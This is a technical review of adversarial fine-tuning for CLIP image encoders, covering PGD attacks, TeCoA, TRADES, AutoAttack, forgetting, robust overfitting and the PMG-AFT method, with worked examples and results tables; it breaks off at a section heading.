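# Preserving pretrained knowledge during adversarial fine-tuning of large vision models

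## Adversarial fine-tuning and how it is measured

Adversarial fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained image model on images deliberately altered to make it fail, with the aim that it learns to classify them correctly. The starting model has usually learned from a very large dataset. CLIP, the model used in most of this work, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The fine-tuning dataset is far smaller, often ImageNet or its reduced version, TinyImageNet. Adversarial fine-tuning makes models harder to fool but worse at much of what they could do before. Researchers have proposed many ways to preserve more of the original ability, nearly all of which modify a handful of procedures published between 2017 and 2022.

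Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model to save compute. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, and few groups have the compute to train CLIP that way from scratch. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning CLIP adversarially for two passes over ImageNet, and estimates that this took about 0.2% of the compute used in the original training.

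### Attacks within a bound

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then fail on a copy that a person could not tell from the original. The altered copy is an adversarial example. To make "could not tell" precise, researchers fix a perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and write it as a fraction of 255 because pixel values run from 0 to 255. At ε = 4/255 a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124, and every pixel in the image may move at once. In symbols, the attacker may submit any image $z$ with $\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original. (Some papers bound the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, written $\ell_2$. Figures under the two kinds of bound are not comparable.)

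The usual way to search this set is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class $y$ a low probability, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which the attacker can read but not change. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so each pixel moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image, and PGD-10 takes ten steps.

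Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the permitted change $\delta$ to each image that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. In practice, this means running PGD on a batch and then taking an ordinary training step on the attacked images. Each step changes the weights, which makes the earlier attacks out of date, so PGD must run again for the next batch. These repeated runs account for the extra computation.

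A small inner maximum for an image guarantees that no permitted change to that image fools the model. But PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (two small classification datasets), found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This conjecture has proved less reliable for testing models than for training them.

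### How CLIP classifies, and how an attack changes the answer

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for texts, trained so that a matching image and text get similar vectors. Such a vector is an embedding. To classify an image among $K$ classes, one writes a text for each, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding:

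$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k}\ \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

with $\phi$ the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the text for class $k$. No training on the classes is necessary, hence "zero-shot", and a new list of texts makes a new classifier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that embeddings have two dimensions instead of several hundred. The texts for cat, dog and truck have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and a photograph of a cat has (0.96, 0.28). All four vectors have length one, so each cosine is just a dot product: 0.96 for cat, 0.80 for dog, 0.28 for truck. CLIP answers "cat". To get probabilities one applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the three scores and divides by their sum, giving 0.42, 0.36 and 0.21. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here 0.86. (Implementations usually multiply the cosines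 by a constant first, which sharpens the probabilities and leaves the ranking alone.)

Suppose an attacker leaves the texts unchanged but alters the pixels within the bound so that the image embedding rotates to (0.8, 0.6). The cosines become 0.80, 0.96 and 0.60, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.33, the loss rises to 1.10, and CLIP classifies the image as "dog". Tripling the length of the image vector would not change any of these numbers, because a cosine depends only on direction.

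### TeCoA, the usual baseline

*Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, first posted in December 2022) posed the problem of making CLIP robust on datasets outside the fine-tuning data. Its method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), applies the nested problem above to the way CLIP classifies images.

1. Write one text for each class in the fine-tuning data and pass the texts through the text encoder. That encoder stays frozen, so these vectors never change.
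2. Take a batch of labelled images and run PGD on their pixels to raise the cross-entropy loss, computed from the cosines exactly as in the cat example.
3. Pass the attacked images through the image encoder, compute the same loss, and update the image encoder's weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated encoder.

For one attacked image $z$ with label $y$ the loss is

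$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}$$

Lowering the contrastive loss pulls the image embedding towards the text of its own class and away from the texts of the other classes on the list. The loss does not depend on classes outside the list or on where the original CLIP would have placed the image. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute the large drop in accuracy on other datasets to the omission of classes outside the list.

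Mao and colleagues also tried the same loss with visual prompt tuning, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small addition to the input. Prompt tuning did better than fine-tuning without the texts but worse with them. Later work mostly used fine-tuning. Step 2 is still the normal way to attack CLIP. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), for example, describes the same cross-entropy attack with the same sort of hand-written template. CLIP's robust accuracy therefore depends on both the image encoder and the particular list of texts.

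### TRADES and the KL divergence

TeCoA trains only on attacked images. Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019 for ordinary classifiers. Its loss has two terms, one for classifying clean images correctly and one for keeping predictions on attacked images close to those on clean images. Several methods for preserving CLIP's knowledge use a loss of the same form.

The robust error is the share of images that the model gets wrong under at least one permitted change. It equals the natural error (the share it gets wrong unaltered) plus the boundary error (the share it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its decision changes). Reducing one of these two errors can increase the other. In a toy example by Zhang and colleagues, inputs are points on a line and the true label flips every ε. A classifier that always predicts the true label has no natural error but a robust error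 of 100%, because every point is within ε of a flip. If a classifier always gives the same answer, its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

TRADES therefore gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is plain cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the model's predictions when an attacker alters the image, and it measures that change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of class probabilities $p$ and $q$, the definition is

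$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the lists agree and positive otherwise. In the cat example, $p$ is (0.42, 0.36, 0.21) before the attack, $q$ is (0.33, 0.39, 0.27) after it, and the divergence is about 0.019. The order in which a method puts the lists matters because swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result, although in this example the two values agree to three decimals.

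The attack in the second term maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x$, so TRADES adds a little random noise to $x$ before the first step. The second term does not use the label, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. Both predictions come from the network being trained, and TRADES does not use a frozen copy of the pretrained network as a reference.

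The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between robust accuracy and clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 2019 and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. The formulation has changed little since. *SORA* (2026) still sets 1/λ to 6 on CIFAR-10, as Zhang and colleagues recommended, and uses PGD-10 as the inner attack.

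### Two settings that share a name

Papers on adversarial fine-tuning study two different problems. In one, studied by Mao and colleagues, the starting model is CLIP, which has broad knowledge but almost no adversarial robustness. Researchers fine-tune it on a single dataset, then test it zero-shot on many others, with and without attacks. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tune on TinyImageNet and test on 15 other datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) follows the same plan with ImageNet. The pretrained knowledge to preserve is CLIP's ability to recognise classes that are not in the fine-tuning data.

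The other setting starts from a network that has already had adversarial training on a large dataset. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) pretrained adversarially on ImageNet, gives it a new classification layer, and adapts it by adversarial training to a new task such as classifying CIFAR-10 images, bird species or dog breeds. It then tests the model on that same task, under attack at ε = 8/255 in its main comparison. The model has no text encoder, and the evaluation is not zero-shot. The aim is to carry over the robustness itself, and results fell considerably when training began from an ordinary ResNet-50. A technique that works in one setting may fail in the other because "pretrained knowledge" means something different in each.

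The perturbation bounds also differ, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without its ε. According to their supplement, Wang and colleagues use PGD-10 at ε = 1/255 for both training and testing in their CIFAR-100 experiments, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues train at 2/255 and 4/255.

### Why AutoAttack is a stricter test than PGD

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a specified attack. An attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

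Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability so near 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the loss is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant causes this without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein did the reverse on a published CIFAR-10 model at ε = 0.031. PGD was ineffective on the original scores, but dividing them by a constant made its estimate of robustness much more accurate.

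Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step of 2ε, halves the step when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between the correct class and a rival by another gap between scores, so that rescaling cancels out. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
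- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all, only up to 5,000 queries to the model, so vanishing gradients cannot stop it.

AutoAttack has no settings for the user to tune, which removes the risk of weakening the attack by tuning it badly. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of the more than 50 published models tested, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It remains a common choice, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses its four component attacks. For CLIP, one runs it on the cosine scores.

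### Three problems called overfitting

The literature uses "overfitting" for at least three things that can go wrong, and a cure for one need not touch the others.

Forgetting is a loss of accuracy, compared with the pretrained model, on data outside the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can cause it even without adversarial images. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clean TinyImageNet images, accuracy rose on TinyImageNet and fell on the other datasets. Adversarial fine-tuning with TeCoA also cut clean accuracy substantially.

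Robust overfitting develops as training continues, and it appears on the fine-tuning data itself. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. Stopping early cut the robust test error on CIFAR-10 from 31.1% to 28.4% with an $\ell_2$ bound of 128/255. Liu and colleagues measure robust overfitting as the best robust accuracy during training minus the final robust accuracy. With plain adversarial training, the accuracy of their robust ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 fell from a best of 51.84% to a final 49.41%, a gap of 2.43 points.

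The remaining problem is robustness that holds only on the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on TinyImageNet may resist attacks on TinyImageNet photographs but fail on attacked photographs of flowers or aircraft of kinds that TinyImageNet lacks. The original CLIP had almost no robustness on flowers to begin with, so this failure is not forgetting. Comparing robust accuracy on the fine-tuning data with zero-shot robust accuracy on other datasets reveals the problem. Early stopping may not fix this if the stopping point is chosen by robust accuracy on held-out images from the fine-tuning data, because that accuracy does not measure robustness on flowers.

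Wang and colleagues use "overfitting" for both forgetting and this narrow robustness, and cite work on robust overfitting in the same discussion. They attribute the first two to fine-tuning moving the weights too far from their pretrained values, and show that adversarial fine-tuning moves them further than clean fine-tuning does. Whether that distance causes the damage or merely accompanies it is disputed.

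## What is lost in adversarial fine-tuning without a constraint

TeCoA makes CLIP more robust but greatly lowers its clean accuracy. In 2024 Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model with a fairly small ViT-B/32 image encoder on TinyImageNet, then measured clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets. Mean clean accuracy was 59.98% for the original model, 54.76% after ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered images, and 46.99% after TeCoA with PGD-10 at ε = 1/255. Mean robust accuracy under the same attack rose from 17.38% to 26.96%.

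About 40% of the drop in accuracy (5.22 of 12.99 points) appears with ordinary fine-tuning, which involves no attack, though this share varies a lot between datasets. On Oxford Pets, which asks for cat and dog breeds, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 85.93% to 75.00%, and TeCoA lowered it only a little further, to 70.31%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by less than a point and TeCoA by almost 23.

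TeCoA also reduced accuracy on TinyImageNet, from 56.03% to 48.83%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 58.59%. Forgetting cannot explain a loss on the dataset used for training. Some of the 13 points probably come from the known trade-off between robust and clean accuracy, which would exist even if the model had forgotten nothing.

### Better on ImageNet, worse elsewhere

In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-L/14 encoder on ImageNet for two epochs (passes over the data). Fine-tuning with TeCoA at ε = 2/255 raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered mean accuracy over 13 zero-shot datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%.

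Adversarial training made the encoder better at sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes but worse on all 13 other datasets, so it did not simply degrade the encoder. ImageNet accuracy went from 1.8 points above the zero-shot mean to 20.2 points above it (arithmetic). The encoder had fitted ImageNet's kind of photograph and its list of classes. Memorising individual pictures would not explain the gain, because ImageNet accuracy was measured on validation images that the encoder never trained on.

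The loss of accuracy seems to depend more on whether a dataset shares ImageNet's classes than on whether its images are photographs. ImageNet-Sketch shows ImageNet's classes as drawings, and accuracy there fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. On Stanford Cars, which contains ordinary photographs labelled by make and model, it fell from 77.9% to 50.1%.

The gain on ImageNet does not appear in every run. Mao and colleagues' released ViT-B/32 checkpoint, trained on ImageNet at ε = 1/255, reaches 54.6% on clean ImageNet images, down from 62.2% for the original model. Schlarmann and colleagues repeated the training at the same bound, with two epochs and ten attack steps instead of ten epochs and two steps, and got 70.3%. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.41% to 52.38% after TeCoA on ImageNet. The zero-shot mean dropped by 9 to 14 points in all three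 runs (our calculation). Training settings apparently decide whether accuracy on the fine-tuning data rises or falls. Where it falls, general damage to the encoder could also explain much of the zero-shot loss.

### Where the losses fall

These are clean accuracies (%) from the ViT-L/14 models that Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA, ε = 2/255 | TeCoA, ε = 4/255 |
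|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.8 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 79.6 |
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| Mean of 13 zero-shot datasets | 73.1 | 60.0 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet (fine-tuning data) | 74.9 | 80.2 | 75.2 |

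The largest losses are on datasets that need fine distinctions (car models, flower species, aircraft variants) or that look nothing like everyday photographs. Aircraft accuracy fell by fewer points than car accuracy only because it started lower, and more than half of it was gone at a perturbation bound of 2/255. Doubling the bound lowered accuracy on cars and flowers by another 12 to 13 points each (calculated), while ImageNet accuracy ended close to its level before fine-tuning.

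*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss after repeating TeCoA with a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, using a two-step PGD attack at ε = 1/255. Mean clean accuracy over 14 other datasets fell from 62.03% to 51.35%. Accuracy fell most on Food101, from 83.83% to 55.79%, and on Cars it fell from 52.13% to 34.12%. The order of losses across datasets varies between studies, however. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, aircraft accuracy hardly changed (15.81% to 15.21%), while EuroSAT accuracy halved (40.99% to 20.07%).

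Narrower fine-tuning data may cause larger accuracy losses. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports results for TeCoA fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, again at ε = 1/255. Accuracy fell from 65.43% to 36.71% on flowers and from 20.07% to 5.43% on aircraft. In Xing and colleagues' results, the starting accuracies were almost identical, but accuracy on flowers fell by 14.0 points rather than 28.7. Their training settings may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

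### Inside a vision-language model

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA also use CLIP's image encoder, connecting it to a language model that writes captions and answers questions about images. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the original encoder with the TeCoA encoders, changed nothing else, and tested the systems on clean images.

The caption scores here use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches several written by people. On the COCO dataset, LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 115.5 with the original encoder, 98.4 with TeCoA at 2/255 and 88.3 with TeCoA at 4/255. On Flickr30k, the scores were 77.5, 57.1 and 48.6. Accuracy on TextVQA, where questions require reading words in the picture, fell from 37.1% to 24.1% at 2/255 and 20.7% at 4/255. A bigger language model did not make up for the weaker encoder, as the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 119.1 to 99.4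 on COCO at 2/255.

The systems also made more mistakes about what was in the picture. POPE is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and its F1 score penalises both reporting absent objects and missing present ones. The mean score was 84.5 with the original encoder, 75.9 with TeCoA at 2/255 and 72.2 at 4/255. In one example, LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder fails to recognise the many people plainly visible in the picture.

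Some of the knowledge that appears lost may survive in the new encoder in a form that the language model cannot use, because the language model learned to work with the original encoder's outputs. Retraining the layers that connect the encoder to the language model might recover it.

### Proposed causes of forgetting

According to the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), Mao and colleagues designed TeCoA because they concluded that standard adversarial training breaks the match between image and text embeddings that CLIP learned in pretraining. TeCoA puts the texts back into the training objective, but the losses described above remain. Researchers have offered several explanations for these remaining losses and have only partly tested them.

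TeCoA trains on a fixed list of class texts, and Schlarmann and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the classes missing from that list. If two flower species differ mainly along a direction in which ImageNet's class texts are nearly alike, moving the species closer together along that direction hardly changes the training loss, so training does nothing to keep them apart. The small drop on ImageNet-Sketch and the large one on cars fit this account. The drop on CIFAR-10 fits it less well, since its classes are everyday animals and vehicles.

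*Quality Text, Robust Vision* offers a partial test by attacking 10,000 ImageNet images and measuring cosine similarities in CLIP's embedding space. TeCoA's attack lowered the mean similarity between an image and its class text from 0.285 to 0.120, and the similarity to a detailed caption from 0.313 to 0.203. The paper concludes that TeCoA overfits to the class texts. The attack is aimed mainly at the class text, but caption similarity still fell by about a third. The measurement also concerns the attacked images, not what the model forgets after training on them.

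Xing and colleagues varied both the loss and the training data. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with a contrastive loss on ImageNet, still with class names as the texts, brought no improvement over earlier methods. Giving each ImageNet image a machine-written caption improved robustness, and using images and texts from the web improved it more. Both the texts and the range of images therefore seem to matter, at least for robustness.

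TeCoA's loss depends only on cosine similarity, so training may change the length of image embeddings freely. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that this harms systems that use the embeddings without normalising them. Changes in length cannot explain the drop in zero-shot classification performance, because that task also uses only cosine similarity. They also don't easily explain the drop in LLaVA's performance, because LLaVA takes its input from the encoder's second-last layer, before the final embedding is computed.

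Their closest measurement is the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' embeddings of the same clean image, averaged over 500 ImageNet validation images. It was 236.9 for TeCoA at 2/255 and 292.7 at 4/255. For comparison, the strongest attack they could find at 4/255 moved the original model's embeddings by 903.8. TeCoA clearly moves the embeddings of even clean images, but this distance combines changes in length and direction, so the claim about length is still supported only by argument.

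Wang and colleagues attribute the larger shift in weights under adversarial fine-tuning to adversarial examples falling well outside the distribution of natural images. TeCoA lost 7.77 points more than ordinary fine-tuning (a calculated difference), which is consistent with this explanation but also with almost any other in which adversarial training does harm. Wang and colleagues did not measure how far the attacked images lay from natural ones or whether that distance predicted the damage.

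Some evidence from ordinary fine-tuning suggests that displaced embeddings are a useful warning sign. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the drift of a model's internal representations predicted how much zero-shot accuracy it lost. The paper's initial hypothesis, that attention inside the encoder becomes more concentrated as the model forgets, held only in part. Attention reflected how much the model had adapted to its new task. Representation drift may not cause the loss of accuracy, and adversarial fine-tuning may behave differently.

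### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter first described robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), for ordinary classifiers without a text encoder. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 8/255, in which the learning rate (the size of each weight update) drops sharply at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error under PGD-10 reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

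Robust error also rose after reaching its lowest point on other datasets. It went from 39.0% to a final 45.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks did not prevent the rise, although larger networks were more robust overall.

A simple remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on images held out from training. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images held out, a ResNet-18 reached 46.9% robust test error, almost matching the 46.7% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Other standard remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Cutout, which masks part of each image, finished at 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, at 49.1%. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 additional unlabelled images gave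 a clear further improvement, lowering the error to 40.2%.

Early stopping alone matched most of the gains from recent adversarial training algorithms. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training stopped at its best checkpoint had 42.3% robust error, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES with the same network and 20-step attack. When TRADES training continued, its robust error rose to 50.6%. A new method can therefore look better than a baseline merely because the baseline was trained for too long.

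Early stopping does not appear to prevent forgetting. Xing and colleagues measured robustness on TinyImageNet after every epoch and stopped training when it had not improved for ten epochs, but their TeCoA model still lost 10.7 points of clean zero-shot accuracy (my calculation). Schlarmann and colleagues trained for only two epochs and lost 13.1 points at 2/255.

### The recovered share

Methods that try to limit forgetting start from different models and test on different datasets, so their raw gains are hard to compare. A more useful figure is the share of the lost clean zero-shot accuracy that a method wins back:

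$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{original} - \text{baseline}}$$

Here "baseline" means the accuracy after unconstrained fine-tuning, normally with TeCoA. If, hypothetically, the original CLIP has a clean zero-shot accuracy of 70%, TeCoA reduces it to 50%, and a new method reaches 62%, then the new method recovers 12 of the 20 lost points, so its recovered share is 60%. A method that does worse than TeCoA has a negative share.

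The recovered share doesn't measure robustness. The original CLIP has a recovered share of 100% but almost no robust accuracy, so the share means little without the robust accuracy. The share also depends on how well the baseline was trained. With a ViT-B/32 at ε = 1/255, zero-shot accuracy is 13.8 points below the original for the checkpoint from Mao and colleagues, and 11.0 points below for the one that Schlarmann and colleagues retrained (calculated differences). Any method with zero-shot accuracy between the baseline and the original will have a higher recovered share against the weaker checkpoint.

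## Matching the predictions and attention of a frozen copy

A class label carries little information. The label for the cat photograph is just "cat", whereas the original CLIP also rates "dog" as more likely than "truck". TeCoA trains only on the label, so one response to forgetting is to train on the original model's probabilities as well. Researchers keep a frozen copy of the pretrained CLIP alongside the network being trained and penalize differences between their outputs.

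Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that pretraining has already given CLIP features that work on many kinds of images, and that fine-tuning on one dataset should preserve them. They prefer to constrain what the network computes rather than its weights, because the existing weight-based methods were not designed for zero-shot robust accuracy.

### How PMG-AFT works

Their method, PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning), adds two terms to TeCoA's loss:

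$$L = L_{\mathrm{robust}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{general}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

One training step goes as follows, with the text encoder frozen as in TeCoA.

1. Attack each image $x$ as TeCoA does, which gives $x_a$.
2. Pass $x_a$ through the network in training to get its class probabilities, $P_{\mathrm{adv}}$.
3. Pass the same $x_a$ through the frozen copy to get $P_{\mathrm{ori}}$.
4. Pass the clean image $x$ through the network in training to get $P_{\mathrm{clean}}$.
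5. Compute the three terms below, average them over the batch, and update the image encoder.

$$L_{\mathrm{robust}} = -\log P_{\mathrm{adv}}(y), \quad L_{\mathrm{general}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{ori}}), \quad L_{\mathrm{clean}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

$L_{\mathrm{robust}}$ is TeCoA's loss. $L_{\mathrm{general}}$ compares the predictions of the fine-tuned network and the frozen copy on the same attacked image. The frozen copy is used only in this term and never receives a clean image. $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ compares the fine-tuned network's predictions on the attacked and clean versions of an image. It is nearly the second term of TRADES, but the order of the two predictions in the divergence is reversed, and the attack maximizes the classification loss instead of the divergence.

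In the cat example, the attacked image had probabilities of 0.33, 0.39 and 0.27 for cat, dog and truck. Suppose the frozen copy gives the same attacked image 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23. Then $L_{\mathrm{robust}}$ is 1.10, $L_{\mathrm{general}}$ is about 0.010 and $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is about 0.019. All three terms push the probability of "cat" up, because both sets of reference probabilities have a higher value for "cat" than $P_{\mathrm{adv}}$ does.

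$L_{\mathrm{general}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{robust}}$ can conflict. At the start of training, the trained network and its frozen copy are identical, so $L_{\mathrm{general}}$ is zero and any attack that fools one fools the other. As the trained network changes, attacks made for it should fool the copy less often. But when an attack does fool the copy, $L_{\mathrm{general}}$ pulls the trained network towards a wrong class while $L_{\mathrm{robust}}$ pulls it towards the right one.

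Like TeCoA's loss, $L_{\mathrm{general}}$ depends only on an image's similarities to the class texts, here TinyImageNet's 200, so it does not protect distinctions that those texts do not capture.

In their supplement, Wang and colleagues argue theoretically that minimising $L_{\mathrm{robust}} + L_{\mathrm{general}}$ maximises the mutual information between the two networks' predictions. However, they define $H(P_{\mathrm{adv}}, P_{\mathrm{ori}})$ as a cross-entropy, then mistakenly expand it with an identity that holds for joint entropy. The case for $L_{\mathrm{general}}$ therefore depends on experiments.

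The extra passes through the networks make training slower. On two RTX 3090 graphics cards, an epoch on TinyImageNet took 849 seconds with PMG-AFT, 551 with TeCoA and 234 with ordinary fine-tuning. PMG-AFT therefore took 54% longer than TeCoA, although ten epochs still finish in under two and a half hours. PGD runs only against the network being trained, so the most compute-intensive step does not double.

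### Results on 16 datasets

Wang and colleagues used PMG-AFT to fine-tune a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet with α = β = 1, then tested it on the same 16 datasets as their TeCoA baseline, under PGD-10 at ε = 1/255. Mean robust accuracy was 31.95%, compared with 26.96% for TeCoA. Mean clean accuracy was 55.71%, compared with 46.99% for TeCoA and slightly above the mean for ordinary fine-tuning. The recovered share, calculated from the reported figures, is about 67%, or 71% excluding TinyImageNet, which is not a zero-shot test. PMG-AFT also outperformed TeCoA under AutoAttack.

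A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Dataset | Clean, original CLIP | Clean, TeCoA | Clean, PMG-AFT | Robust, TeCoA | Robust, PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.52 | 66.79 | 83.98 | 40.82 | 66.99 |
| EuroSAT | 50.84 | 18.88 | 35.28 | 12.57 | 24.15 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.93 | 70.31 | 84.76 | 28.13 | 33.59 |
| Flowers | 48.82 | 36.13 | 42.96 | 23.05 | 23.43 |
| Food101 | 75.00 | 52.81 | 66.40 | 14.45 | 14.92 |
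| ImageNet | 61.99 | 43.67 | 56.75 | 16.48 | 17.26 |
| TinyImageNet (fine-tuning data) | 56.03 | 48.83 | 46.87 | 19.33 | 14.84 |
| Mean of 16 | 59.98 | 46.99 | 55.71 | 26.96 | 31.95 |

The PCAM column in the published table of clean accuracies is wrong, but the averages are correct. The table gives the same accuracies for PCAM, a dataset of tissue images, as for Stanford Cars (37.89% for TeCoA and 48.24% for PMG-AFT). The ablation table in the supplement lists PCAM accuracies of 54.29% for TeCoA and 57.81% for PMG-AFT, and only these values reproduce the published averages.

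The gains in clean accuracy are broad. PMG-AFT recovers almost everything TeCoA lost on Oxford Pets and about half of what it lost on EuroSAT. The gains in robust accuracy are much less even. CIFAR-10 alone accounts for about a third of the improvement in the mean, and without it the mean gain would be about 3.7 points instead of 5. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT together account for more than 60% of the improvement (calculated here). On Flowers, Food101, ImageNet, aircraft and Caltech-101, PMG-AFT gains less than a point or nothing.

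The CIFAR-10 figure in particular is suspect. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested at larger bounds, PMG-AFT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.28% at both ε = 2/255 and 4/255, though doubling the bound should normally make the attack more damaging. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 8.07% to 1.36%, the same as TeCoA's at 4/255. *Diversifying Counterattacks* later tested models fine-tuned on TinyImageNet at 4/255, using the same kind of attack, PGD-10, at the same bound. It reported 15.79% for PMG-AFT on CIFAR-10 and 11.83% for TeCoA, so PMG-AFT still led, but by about 4 points instead of 34.

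### Does lower robustness on TinyImageNet mean less overfitting?

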